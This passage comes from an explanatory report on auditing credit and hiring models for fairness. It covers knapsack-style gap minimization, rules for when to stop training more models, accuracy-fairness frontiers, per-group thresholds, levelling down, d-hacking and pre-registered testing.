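| Most accurate decisions | Approve all five | Approve the first two |
| Accuracy lost by reversing each decision (points) | 8, 6, 4, 2, 1 | 6, 2, 1, 2, 6 |

The most accurate rule has an expected accuracy of 69%, and its selection rates are 100% for group A and 40% for group B. This 60-point gap narrows by 20 points each time the lender refuses someone in group A or approves one more person in group B.

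The lender loses the least accuracy by refusing the applicant with a 55% chance and approving the one with a 45% chance. Each change lowers accuracy by one point, and together they reduce the gap to 20 points. Approving the applicant with a 40% chance lowers accuracy by two more points and closes the gap. The lender now approves four people in each group, and its accuracy is 65%.

Instead of approving the applicant who has a 40% chance, the lender could refuse the applicant in group A who has a 60% chance. The accuracy is again 65% and the gap is again zero, but only three people in each group get loans. Accuracy and the gap give no reason to prefer one solution over the other, though applicants would surely prefer the one that grants more loans.

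Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, after a hiker who wants to pack the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. Here each item is a reversed decision. Its weight is the accuracy lost, its value is how much it narrows the gap, and the weight limit is the tolerance. Knapsack problems can be very hard when every item has a different value, but this one is easy because every useful reversal within a group narrows the gap equally. Within each group, the lender should therefore start with the reversals that lose the least accuracy. A computer sorts each group's reversals by accuracy lost, then tries every number of reversals in group A. For each number, it adds the group B reversals that lose the least accuracy until it reaches the tolerance.

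Gaps in true or false positive rates are slightly harder to minimize, because reversals within a group no longer have equal value. The researchers start with the reversals that have the most value per unit of accuracy lost. With N people, the resulting gap is at most about 1/N larger than the smallest possible gap.

Always starting with the reversals that reduce accuracy least amounts to using a separate threshold for each group. In the example, the lender approves people in group A if their chance of repaying is at least 60%, and people in group B if it is at least 40%. This is a form of post-processing, and the lender has to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision.

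The ten applicants also show why choosing at random works badly. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to approve or refuse them, and 20 of these are within four points of the best accuracy. Those 20 have an average gap of 37 points, and only two of them have no gap.

### What deliberate and random searches found

The researchers applied this method to the German Credit and Adult datasets and to Health, which contains 184,308 patient records. They compared men with women in German Credit and Adult, and people over 60 with younger people in Health. Nobody knows the true probabilities for these people, so the researchers estimated them with logistic regression. Estimates from XGBoost gave similar results.

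Removing the whole gap in selection rates lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on German Credit and Health, and by slightly more than two points on Adult.

They also tried two kinds of random search. In one, they drew at random from all the near-best sets of decisions, and in the other, they trained 1,000 logistic regressions with random settings and kept the near-best ones. A typical random pick had a much larger gap than the fairest choice at the same tolerance. Taking the fairest of many picks gave mixed results. On German Credit, with a tolerance of two points, the fairest of 40 random sets of decisions would have a gap about 46% smaller than that of the most accurate rule. On Health, drawing random sets of decisions did little to reduce the gap, though the logistic regressions did better.

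These results cover every possible way of deciding about the people in the data, not just models that a firm could train. For the 1,000 people in German Credit, there are about 5 × 10⁶⁵ near-best classifications with a tolerance of half a point, and about 6 × 10¹¹⁹ with two points. Most of them follow no sensible rule and may treat two nearly identical people differently. In large datasets, most also use almost the whole tolerance, because there are far more ways to reverse many decisions than to reverse a few. By contrast, the near-best logistic regressions used, on average, about 40% of the tolerance on German Credit, 15% on Adult and 2% on Health.

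The fairest set of decisions is therefore best treated as a target. A lender with good probability estimates may get close to it by using a separate threshold for each group. If the lender can't use group membership in its decisions, it may not get close, and the half-point figure doesn't show that it has a fairer model available.

Removing the gap also affects some groups more than others. On German Credit, it meant reversing the decisions for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men. The data include fewer women than men, so reversing one woman's decision changes the women's selection rate more than reversing one man's changes the men's.

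### When to stop training more models

A developer who trains models at random never knows whether the next one would be fairer. Critics of a legal duty to search for alternatives argue that the search could go on forever. Hays and colleagues propose a rule for when to stop.

The developer first decides how large an expected improvement would justify training one more model. This is the cost of training a model divided by the value of narrowing the gap by one point. The expected improvement is

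the chance that the next model beats the best so far × the average improvement if it does

The developer doesn't know either number, so the rule uses an upper limit for each. The improvement can't be larger than the best gap so far, because the gap can't fall below zero. After t models, where t is at least 2, the upper limit for the chance at 95% confidence is

1 − (20(t − 1) + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

This comes to 11% after 60 models and 4% after 200. These limits are cautious. Before the search begins, each of the first 61 models is equally likely to be the fairest, so the chance that it will be the 61st is only 1.6%. The limit is higher because it must hold whenever the developer decides to stop, even after an unlucky run of models.

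Suppose the lender's smallest gap so far is 5 points. After 60 models, training one more would narrow that gap by at most about 0.6 points on average, and after 200, by at most 0.2 points. If the lender has decided that a 0.2-point improvement doesn't justify training another model, it can stop after slightly more than 200 and show a court the calculation.

To test the rule, Hays and colleagues drew a sample of 3,000 people from a dataset and trained 5,000 models of one type, each on a different random part of the sample. They did this with 45 samples for each combination of dataset and model type. The largest and smallest gaps often differed by about 20 points, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5. But those gaps are the extremes among thousands of models. The standard deviation of the gap was between 1 and 5 points, so a developer who trains a few dozen models should expect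 an improvement much smaller than 20 points.

Most of the benefit came from the early models. After about 60 models, each new one narrowed the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than 10. A developer following the rule would typically have trained tens of models more than necessary, and sometimes even more. The extra models would have cost little, since Hays and colleagues estimate that training all of their roughly 4 million models would cost about $165 on rented computers. Lenders often have far more data, which makes each model more expensive to train but probably also makes the gap vary less.

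Under the 95% guarantee, the upper limit should be too low in at most 5% of searches. It was never too low with the standard models on the mortgage data, but on the employment data it was too low in 16% to 38% of searches, depending on the type of model. The smallest measured gap is partly due to luck, and the guarantee relies on the assumption that the role of luck doesn't shrink as the search continues. Hays and colleagues blame the failures on their artificial set-up, which drew repeatedly from a fixed pool of models. They expect the assumption to hold in practice and may be right, but their experiments don't show that it does.

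The rule also applies to only one training recipe at a time. A lender using the New York mortgage data could correctly show that training more logistic regressions, which had an average gap of 30 points, would not help, yet miss that boosted trees were more accurate and had an average gap of 19 points. After stopping under the rule, it usually makes sense to try a different recipe.

### Mathematical limits and hard searches

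A lender accused of discrimination might reply that accurate predictions make a gap between groups unavoidable, or that finding the fairest model is too difficult. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* finds that each defence has limited merit.

A perfect predictor approves exactly the people who will repay. In the lender's test data, 60 of 100 people in group A and 40 of 100 in group B repaid, so a perfect predictor's approval rates would differ by 20 points. Closing that gap requires at least 20 wrong decisions, such as refusing 20 people in group A who repaid or approving 20 in group B who defaulted. The other 180 of the 200 decisions would still be right, for an accuracy of 90%. A gap is therefore unavoidable only above 90% accuracy, and Model 1's accuracy is 80%.

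The general result measures performance by utility, the true positive rate minus λ times the false positive rate, where λ is how much the lender cares about false positives. A rule with no gap and at least the same utility exists whenever the current model's utility is no higher than

1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (difference in repayment rates)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups with the higher and lower repayment rates, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who repay and default. The lender has λ = 1, so the limit is 1 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. Model 1's utility is 0.76 − 0.16 = 0.60, well below the limit.

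The theorem is consistent with the example with ten applicants, in which closing the gap lowered accuracy from 69% to 65%. The theorem concerns rules chosen by someone who already knows who will repay, while the lender in the example knows only probabilities and can't do better than 69%. The theorem shows that arithmetic alone doesn't make the gap necessary, but it doesn't show that the lender could train a fairer model.

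The second defence rests on a proof that finding a less discriminatory rule is NP-complete, even for a lender that knows the repayment rate of every type of applicant, so no known method can solve every case in a reasonable time. The problem is hard because the rule has to treat people with the same features alike, and each type of applicant contains a different mix of the two groups. Approving one type might widen the gap by three points, another might narrow it by five, and a third might widen it by two. With thousands of types, finding a combination that adds up to exactly zero can take an enormous amount of computation. The knapsack method avoids this by deciding about each person separately and taking their group into account.

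But a lender rarely needs the exact minimum. The same paper gives a method for getting within any chosen percentage of the smallest possible gap, in time that grows with the cube of the problem's size. The mathematical difficulty can therefore excuse a lender for missing a slightly fairer rule, but not for leaving a large gap. Like the proof, the method assumes that the lender knows its applicants' repayment rates, so a lender with limited data may not be able to train such a model.

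## Tracing the trade-off between accuracy and fairness

An auditor with a set of models to compare can plot their accuracy against their disparity. The plot shows how much of the deployed model's disparity the lender could have avoided without losing accuracy, and how much accuracy the lender would have to give up to reduce the disparity further.

### Drawing the frontier

Suppose the lender's developer trains two more models, Models 5 and 6. The gap in the table is the difference in true positive rates between groups A and B.

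| Model | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 18 | Models 2 and 5 |
| 2 | 80% | 5 | None |
| 3 | 79% | 10 | Model 2 |
| 4 | 77% | 2 | None |
| 5 | 81% | 14 | None |
| 6 | 78% | 4 | None |

The frontier can be drawn on a plot of the six models, with the gap on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Models 1 and 3 are dominated, meaning that for each of them another model is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. The other four form the frontier, in the order 5, 2, 6, 4.

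Model 6 only just belongs on the frontier. The lender could use Model 2 for a random two-thirds of applicants and Model 4 for the rest. That would give the same gap as Model 6, 4 points, and an accuracy of 79%, one point higher. If the lender is willing to assign models at random, the frontier becomes two straight lines, from Model 5 to Model 2 and from Model 2 to Model 4, and Model 6 lies below it.

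If the lender has deployed Model 1, the auditor can measure how far it is from the frontier in both fairness and accuracy. The smallest gap on the frontier at 80% accuracy is 5 points, so the lender could have cut Model 1's 18-point gap by 13 points without losing accuracy. Alternatively, it could have used Model 5, which has 81% accuracy and a somewhat smaller gap than Model 1. With a sample of 200 borrowers, the auditor would also have to test whether chance could explain these differences.

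If the lender has deployed Model 5, the distance is zero, but that doesn't make a gap of 14 points acceptable. Switching from Model 5 to Model 2 narrows the gap by 9 points and lowers accuracy by one point. Going on to Model 4 narrows the gap by only 3 more points and lowers accuracy by another 3 points. The first switch looks much more attractive than the second, but somebody still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

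### What the curve depends on

The frontier depends first on which models the developer tried. Without Model 2, only Model 5 would dominate Model 1, and most of Model 1's gap would look unavoidable. On the same test data, adding a candidate can improve the frontier but never worsen it. The lender could therefore have done at least as well as the frontier of its trained models, and possibly better.

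The frontier also depends on the measure of fairness. Say Model 5 approves 52 people in group A and 38 in group B, a gap in selection rates of 14 points. Model 2's gap is 16 points. On a plot that uses selection rates, Model 5 is more accurate and fairer than Model 2, so Model 2 drops off the frontier.

The choice of groups can matter just as much. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained models to predict income from US census data. They measured the largest difference between any two racial groups in either the true or the false positive rate. For the most accurate model, the difference was 38 points with four groups and 16 points with only the two largest.

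Finally, some models reach the frontier because they happened to do well on the test data. Cruz and Hardt guarded against this by using one part of the data to choose models and another to measure them, and an auditor should do the same.

### The case for correcting one good model

An auditor may not need to compare models. If a lender can reach every point on the frontier by adjusting its most accurate model, the auditor can calculate the frontier from that model alone. Cruz and Hardt make a strong case that this is often possible.

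The study measured fairness by equalised odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. It tested four ordinary types of model, both alone and with five methods that make a model fairer by changing its training data or its training, for a total of 20 combinations. Training each combination 50 times with random settings produced 1,000 models for each of 11 tasks. The tasks used six datasets, each with between 49,000 and 2.3 million records.

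For each task, they then took the most accurate model and gave each group its own threshold. They chose the thresholds that kept accuracy as high as possible while holding the gap below a limit, which they varied in steps of one percentage point. At every level of fairness, the adjusted model matched or beat all 1,000 models, within the margin of error. The methods designed to produce fair models therefore gave no better trade-off than adjusting the thresholds, and one of the best of them took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

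For example, the lender's Model 1 gives each borrower a score of 0.8, 0.6 or 0.3, and the lender can set the threshold at 0.7 or 0.5.

| Threshold | Group A: true / false positive rate | Group B: true / false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 67% / 10% | 40% / 3% |
| 0.5 | 83% / 25% | 65% / 10% |

With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, Model 1 has an 18-point gap in true positive rates. If the lender uses 0.7 for group A and 0.5 for group B, the true positive rates are 67% and 65%, and both false positive rates are 10%. Accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. The corrected Model 1 is still more accurate than Model 4, which has the same gap, and the developer doesn't have to retrain it.

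The lender can also stop halfway by applying the higher threshold to a random half of group A. The gap is then 10 points and accuracy is 79%, the same as Model 3. The lender needs to randomise only because Model 1 has just three scores. With finely graded scores, it could pick a threshold in between.

Exact equality is harder because the lender would have to lower group A's true positive rate from 67% to 65% while keeping its false positive rate at 10%, and no threshold does that. The lender could do it by ignoring the scores of about 3% of the applicants in group A and approving one in ten of those applicants at random, but it would then be deliberately making worse decisions about them.

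A group's ROC curve plots its true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. A lender can reach any point below the curve by mixing thresholds and random decisions, but no point above it. Groups can have equal error rates only at points below all of their curves, so the group for which the model works worst limits how low the others' error rates can be. Cruz and Hardt give an example in which allowing a 5-point gap between groups' error rates makes random decisions unnecessary.

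### Comparing models by their scores

With a gap of 5 points, the corrected Model 1 is about 78% accurate, compared with 80% for Model 2. On Cruz and Hardt's account, Model 2's scores must therefore separate good borrowers from bad ones better than Model 1's do.

They check for this by "unprocessing", which means taking a model trained to be fair and choosing the thresholds for each group that give the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the underlying scores are, so they can compare all 1,000 models on equal terms. They argue that some earlier studies made post-processing look bad by applying it to a weaker model than their own method used, and others by requiring it to achieve exact equality while allowing their own method a small gap.

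In the main experiments on census data, the model with the best scores was an ordinary set of boosted trees for two of the five tasks, and a set trained with one of the fairness methods for the other three. A developer who ranked only ordinary models by accuracy would have missed those three. Cruz and Hardt also had to train 1,000 models to find each winner, so their result doesn't suggest that the first decent model is good enough.

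The result has a good theoretical explanation. If a model's scores are close to the true probabilities, they already contain everything useful in the applicant's records, and any other method can only use the same information. Suppose the lender refuses someone in group B with a 70% chance of repaying and approves another member of the group with a 40% chance. Swapping the two decisions leaves the group's selection rate unchanged and makes the lender better off. The lender can continue until it approves everyone in group B above some probability and nobody below it. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) extends this argument to many other measures of fairness and proves that the best possible decisions always follow a separate threshold for each group, whether the developer changes the data, the training or the final decisions.

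The theorem gives auditors a benchmark for a system they didn't build. To locate the frontier, they need only the distribution of true probabilities in each group, which is easier to estimate than an accurate probability for every person. They can then plot the deployed system and see how far it is from the frontier. Wilms and Heitz tried this on the Adult income data with a simple logistic regression and 10,000 pairs of thresholds. Their frontier was better than that of a published method that trains models for accuracy and fairness at the same time. The published method had no access to group membership, but its decisions still resembled separate thresholds for the two groups, presumably because other features revealed each person's group.

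The theorem covers only one fairness measure at a time, and plain thresholds are best in that case. Equalised odds involves two measures, the true and false positive rates, so it can require random decisions. The benchmark also assumes a fixed set of features, so a lender that collects better information about its applicants may be able to improve on it.

### When correcting the best model fails

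*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs cases in which correcting the best model gives terrible results. In a version with loans, half of all applicants repay. Group A makes up 90% of those who repay, and group B makes up 90% of those who default. The lender also knows who has savings. In both groups, 80% of those who repay have savings, compared with 20% of those who default.

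The most accurate rule is to approve everyone in group A and refuse everyone in group B, which is right 90% of the time. Its true positive rate is 100% in group A and zero in group B. Someone trying to correct this rule knowing only its decisions and each applicant's group can't tell applicants in the same group apart. They can therefore equalise the error rates only by treating everybody alike, which is right half the time. But a lender that ignored group membership and approved everyone with savings would be right 80% of the time, with equal error rates in both groups.

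The correction fails because the yes-or-no decisions no longer contain information about savings. The problem disappears if the model outputs probabilities. In group A, the chance of repaying is 97% with savings and 69% without. In group B, it is 31% with savings and 3% without. With thresholds of 80% for group A and 20% for group B, exactly the people with savings are approved. An auditor who wants to test a correction should therefore ask for the model's probabilities as well as its decisions.

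Scores aren't always enough, though. In a second example, Woodworth and colleagues allow the model to use only a few features. It keeps group membership and drops savings, which are slightly less informative. Its scores then contain no information about savings, so the correction does no better than chance.

Cruz and Hardt knew of these examples but found nothing like them in their data. They suggest that boosted trees produce scores close to the true probabilities when the data come in tables. That seems plausible for most lending and hiring data. They didn't test images or text, where a model's scores may be much further from the true probabilities.

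In practice, many lenders don't know their applicants' groups, and discrimination law may forbid them to set separate thresholds for each group. These lenders need a fairer model that applies the same rule to everyone, and to find one they still have to compare several models.

Cruz and Hardt's result concerns what the most accurate model can achieve after correction, so it doesn't justify auditing that model as it stands. Their most accurate income model had a gap of 38 points, which new thresholds could reduce to almost nothing with some loss of accuracy. An auditor who reports only the 38 points describes just one end of the frontier. It would be sensible to add corrected versions of the model to the plot, which takes minutes and requires no retraining.

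### Correcting a model or choosing another one

Two studies by the same three researchers seem to disagree about how much accuracy fairness costs. Both use the same four projects, in which an organisation can help only a limited number of people or places:

- Johnson County, Kansas, offers mental health support to 500 people at risk of going to jail.
- San Jose, California, picks 500 apartment buildings and similar properties for safety inspections.
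- El Salvador's education ministry supports 10,000 students at risk of dropping out.
- A simulated programme helps 1,000 school projects that may not reach their goal on the crowdfunding site DonorsChoose.

The researchers measure accuracy as precision, the share of selected cases that needed help. They measure fairness by dividing one group's true positive rate by the other's, so a ratio of 1 means people in need have the same chance of getting help in both groups.

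In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) kept the number of places fixed and changed how many went to each group. They chose the split using data from one period and tested it on a later one. The original disparities were large, and in Johnson County the true positive rate was at least 40% higher for White people than for Black people. The new split removed most of the disparity in all four projects and changed precision by less than one percentage point.

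Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, also tried choosing a fairer model from the ones they had already trained, but this worked badly. In the crowdfunding project, it removed the disparity but cut precision by nearly half. In Johnson County, the average ratio was still 1.27 after a large loss of precision. In San Jose, it didn't reduce the disparity at all.

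The two studies don't conflict, because Lamba and colleagues also tested separate thresholds and again found almost no loss of accuracy. The difference is in the method. Choosing among trained models helps only if one of them happens to be both accurate and fair. The candidates had all learned from the same records and none had been trained to be fair, so they could easily have the same disparity.

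The fairest model may also be one that barely works. About 24% of crowdfunding projects missed their goal, and among the projects the good models picked, the rate was roughly twice that. A model that lost nearly half this precision would do about as well as picking projects at random. Random picks also have equal true positive rates across groups, on average, so the "fair" model here may have been fair because it had learned very little.

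Changing the split between groups keeps the model's ranking and only swaps people near the cut-off. Suppose an organisation has 500 places and gives 40 of them to people with a 52% chance of needing help, instead of to 40 people from the other group with a 55% chance. It expects to reach 40 × 0.03 = 1.2 fewer people in need, which lowers precision by about a quarter of a percentage point. When places are scarce, many people on either side of the cut-off usually have similar scores.

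Rodolfa and colleagues expect correcting for fairness to reduce accuracy more when an organisation has places for a larger share of the population, because the cut-off then falls among people with lower scores and the organisation has to swap more of them. They also expect a larger loss when the model predicts much less well for one group. They found no loss of precision when they varied the number of places in Johnson County, but lending may be different. A lender approves a large share of its applicants, and correcting Model 1 lowered its accuracy by two points.

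Rodolfa and colleagues also tried picking the best model separately for each group, but this didn't improve precision. It was less reliable for Hispanic people, because they made up only 11% of the Johnson County data and a model can easily look better than it is with so few people.

Höltgen and Oliver recommend trying a model that leaves out group membership. In these projects, leaving it out reduced the disparity somewhat for crowdfunding and for students, made no difference in San Jose, and slightly increased the disparity in Johnson County.

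A fairer option may exist even if an auditor's search through existing models fails to find one. Lamba and colleagues point out that other models or settings might have done better, and on the New York mortgage data a different type of model did. The auditor should try both approaches and label the corrected models on the plot so that readers can see which options require the lender to use group membership.

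### When the gap closes because one group does worse

Correcting Model 1 reduced the gap from 18 points to 2, but it didn't help anybody in group B, whose true positive rate stayed at 65%. The gap narrowed because the lender refused ten more people in group A who would have repaid.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They give the example of a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients. A hospital could first lower the threshold for Black patients, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains, it could then raise the threshold for White patients. The second step narrows the gap, but its only effect on patients is that the hospital misses more cancers.

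Levelling down happens because two groups can have equal approval rates at any level. A lender has no gap whether it approves nobody or everybody. Developers usually choose the most accurate option that equalises the rates, which means reversing the least certain decisions in both groups, as in the example with ten applicants. Some people in the worse-off group then gain and some in the better-off group lose.

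With Model 1's scores, raising group B's true positive rate to group A's 83% would require the lender to approve about half of the people in group B with a score of 0.3, and 54 of those 68 people default. Accuracy would fall from 80% to about 70%. Lowering group A's rate to match group B's would reduce accuracy by only two percentage points, so any method that closes the gap with the smallest loss of accuracy will lower group A's rate.

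Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory examples for two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, making small changes to the Fairlearn example. In both, the gap between groups narrowed partly because the better-off group did worse. They also cite research on image recognition in which most fairness methods lowered the true positive rate for every group. The usual reports wouldn't have shown any of this, because they combine the groups' results into a single gap.

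A frontier has the same weakness if it shows only accuracy and the gap:

| Model | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Good borrowers approved, A / B | Defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 18 | 83% / 65% | 16 |
| 1, corrected | 78% | 2 | 67% / 65% | 10 |
| 2 | 80% | 5 | 80% / 75% | 18 |
| 4 | 77% | 2 | 72% / 70% | 17 |
| 6 | 78% | 4 | 82% / 78% | 24 |

The corrected Model 1 and Model 6 are close together on the plot, but Model 6 approves 80 of the 100 good borrowers, while the corrected Model 1 approves only 66. Moving from Model 2 to Model 4 would leave good borrowers in both groups worse off, even though it looks like giving up some accuracy for more fairness.

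Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equality. If the lender had to approve at least 75% of the good borrowers in each group, Models 2 and 6 would pass and the other three would fail. The question then becomes how high the minimum should be, which at least concerns how well people are treated. However, a lower rate for the better-off group isn't always levelling down. Johnson County has a fixed 500 places, so every place it takes from one group goes to someone in another.

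Wilms and Heitz simulated an extreme case. They used a measure of fairness based on how much people benefit from a decision, since a treatment, for example, can help the sick and harm the healthy. The most efficient way to narrow the gap between groups was to refuse the people in one group with the highest probability of success. Those people benefit most from approval, so refusing them lowers their group's average benefit. A model that did this would sit on the frontier, and its position would not look unusual.

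The simplest remedy is to plot each group's error. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, put one group's average loss on each axis. A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model can lower one group's loss without raising the other's. They trained logistic regressions to predict employment and penalised them for treating similar people differently. On all three data samples they tried, the penalised models were far from the frontier, so either men or women could have had better predictions without making the other group's worse.

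Their own method first restricts the choice to models on this frontier. It trains a model to minimise

λ × (loss in group A) + (1 − λ) × (loss in group B)

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Each value of λ gives a different model on the frontier, and the method looks for the value with the best score on whatever measure of fairness the user has chosen. This prevents the sort of levelling down in which everyone loses. It can still pick a model that is worse for group A and only slightly better for group B, so the auditor has to report both groups' results anyway.

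### Estimating the frontier from outside

Drawing a frontier takes data and computing power, which people who complain about a model rarely have. In a US employment discrimination case, the claimant may have to prove that a less discriminatory alternative existed. If the employer uses a large model to assess written applications and video interviews, the claimant can't realistically train dozens of similar models.

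Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose training small models and using them to predict the frontier for large ones. Their method relies on a scaling law, a formula for how a model's performance improves as its size and training data grow. The claimant needs some test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the contested model's size and of how much data its developer used. The employer doesn't have to hand over the model. The claimant then does the following:

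1. Train several small models, each with a different penalty for unfairness, and plot their losses and gaps.
2. Join the lowest points to get a frontier for small models. If possible, repeat this with other sizes and amounts of data.
3. Fit the formula to these frontiers.
4. Put the contested model's size and amount of data into the formula, and measure how far the contested model is from the predicted frontier.

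The formula has the form

loss = C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄ + S(gap)

where N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the number of training records, and S is a curve with three more constants. The gap here is the difference between the groups' average scores. S does not depend on N or D, so making the model larger moves the whole frontier down without changing its shape. This is what allows a claimant to learn the shape from small models. If the formula predicts a gap of 6 points at the contested model's loss, and the contested model has a gap of 15, then about 9 points were avoidable.

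The formula has seven constants, so Cen and colleagues say that as few as seven models could be enough to fit it. But a curve with seven constants can pass close to almost any seven points, so the claimant couldn't tell whether the formula is right. Cen and colleagues recommend training more models if possible.

They describe the method as cautious because a claimant will probably miss some of the best small models and so underestimate how far the contested model is from the frontier. That is reasonable, but they also found that several sets of constants fitted the same points about equally well, and they suggest that a claimant might choose a curve lying entirely below the points. A lower curve makes the contested model look further from the frontier, and an employer's lawyers would certainly object to it.

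The evidence so far comes from simulations. Cen and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial records and trained small neural networks of several sizes with 100 different penalties. The predicted frontiers matched the observed ones well but not perfectly, even though the data violated the theory's assumption that group membership is unrelated to a person's other features. They varied the size of the models but not the amount of data, so they tested only the part of the scaling law that concerns model size. Nobody has yet shown that the method can predict the frontier of a large model trained on real applicants. For now, a claimant would be safer using it to persuade a judge to order access to the employer's model and data than using it to prove that a fairer model existed.

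## Testing and reporting an apparently fairer model

An auditor who compares many models will usually find one with a much smaller measured gap than the deployed model, but part of that difference is luck. Because the test sample contains a limited number of people, each model's measured gap is a little too high or too low, and the model with the smallest measured gap is usually one whose gap was underestimated.

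### Why the fairest of many models looks fairer than it is

Suppose the lender trains 40 models that all have the same true gap of 10 points. Among all future applicants, each model would approve 80% of the good borrowers in group A and 70% of those in group B. The lender tests the models on 2,000 past borrowers, ten times as many as before, including 600 good borrowers in group A and 400 in group B. The standard error of each measured gap is

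√(0.8 × 0.2 / 600 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 400) = 0.028, or 2.8 points.

The smallest of 40 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 2.16 standard deviations below the mean. The fairest-looking model would therefore show a gap of about 10 − 2.16 × 2.8, or 4 points, although it is no fairer than the other 39. With 10 models the smallest gap would be about 5.7 points, and with 200 about 2.3. Each model has a 4% chance of showing a gap below 5 points, but the chance that at least one of the 40 will is 79%. If the lender tested the fairest-looking model on new borrowers, its gap would be about 10 points.

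In practice, the lender tests all 40 models on the same people, so the models' errors are partly correlated and the bias is smaller. If the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.75, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − 0.75), or one half. The winner's measured gap is then about 7 points, still 3 points too low.

Searching can still be worthwhile, because models often do differ. If the true gaps also vary around 10 points, with a standard deviation of 2.8, the fairest-looking of 40 independently tested models would show a gap of about 1.4 points but have a true gap of about 5.7, so about half of its apparent advantage over the average model would be real.

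The ten training runs that included the lender's Model 2 had an average gap of 11.7 points and a standard deviation of 3.5. The smallest of ten random draws from a distribution with that mean and standard deviation would be about 6.3 points, so Model 2's gap of 5 points is not much lower than chance alone would produce. A rule for when to stop searching, like the one Hays and colleagues propose, doesn't correct for this kind of luck.

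### D-hacking

*D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) names the problem after p-hacking, in which researchers analyse their data in different ways until a result looks statistically significant. In d-hacking, or discrimination hacking, a developer tries models until one looks fair on a particular sample. Developers can do this deliberately or without noticing.

They demonstrated it on mortgage records from Boston, measuring the gap in selection rates between men and women. They tested four types of model, including a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between approved and refused applicants. They used the Fairlearn toolkit to train each type to reduce the gap, and repeated this with ten random splits of the data into training and test sets.

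| Type of model | Average gap over ten divisions (points) | Gap on logistic regression's best division (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.61 | 12.79 |
| Logistic regression | 20.08 | 6.74 |
| Random forest | 9.47 | 10.92 |
| Support vector machine | 9.01 | 8.40 |

Logistic regression had by far the largest average gap, but on its best division it looked like the fairest of the four types. Its gap on the other nine divisions averaged 21.6 points. A lender that reported only the best division could present the least fair type of model as the fairest, and the model's accuracy of 92.6% would not raise suspicion. On the German Credit data, logistic regression again had the largest average gap, but a gap of only 0.8 points on its best division. This example is weaker because the four averages were all between 8 and 9.3 points, so no type was clearly the least fair.

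Testing on a second sample from the same population would expose this kind of luck, but it wouldn't show what happens when the population changes. Black and colleagues also trained and tested models in Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and then applied them to a more rural part of the Boston area. They did the same with models that predict income, training and testing them in California and then applying them in Tennessee. The table gives the gaps in selection rates, in points.

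| Type of model | Suffolk County | Rural area | California | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.8 | 12.1 | 7.8 | 10.2 |
| Logistic regression | 8.7 | 30.6 | 3.5 | 9.7 |
| Random forest | 1.0 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 12.7 |
| Support vector machine | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 11.5 |

In both experiments, the fairest model in the original place was not the fairest in the new one. This is weak evidence by itself, because the top two were almost tied in Suffolk County and in California. All eight gaps also grew, which is more worrying. The gap for logistic regression on the mortgage data more than tripled while its accuracy rose from 82% to 92%, so a lender that monitored only accuracy would have thought the model had improved.

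US courts have long expected people who allege discrimination to show that a disparity isn't just random variation. Black and colleagues argue that a company that claims its model is fair should have to meet a comparable standard. They want developers to register their fairness tests in advance, record every analysis they run, and make it easy for customers to test a model on their own data.

### Fixing the rules before the search

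An auditor can guard against most of this by separating the search for a fairer model from the test of whether it is fairer.

1. Before seeing any results, write down the measure of disparity, the groups, the reference model, the tolerance, and the rule for picking a winner.
2. Divide the records at random into a search sample and a test sample, and put the test sample aside.
3. Train and compare models on the search sample, and log every one of them, including the failures.
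4. Pick one model by the rule, then measure it and the deployed model once on the test sample.
5. If several finalists go to the test, correct for the number of tests.
6. Repeat the measurement on records from the places and the period in which the lender will use the model.

The correction in step 5 is needed because each extra test adds another chance that a model will look fairer by luck. If the lender tests 40 models that are no fairer than the deployed one, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is an 87% chance that at least one model will seem fairer, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so five finalists would each be tested at the 1% significance level.

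The same problem arises if the lender doesn't like the result, adjusts the model and tests it again on the same sample. After a few rounds, the lender is using the test sample to search for a model. The lender then needs new records, or at least has to count every round as another test.

Even one properly separated test can be inconclusive if the sample is small. On the original 200 borrowers, Model 2's gap was 13.3 points smaller than Model 1's. Suppose the two models classify 12 of the 100 good borrowers differently, six in each group. The standard error of the difference is then about 7.2 points, and its 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 27.4, so Model 2 might not be fairer. With ten times as many borrowers and the same pattern, the interval would be 8.9 to 17.8 points, and the auditor could be confident that Model 2 is fairer. Both intervals assume that the auditor chose Model 2 before looking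 at these borrowers.

### Testing whether a model can be improved

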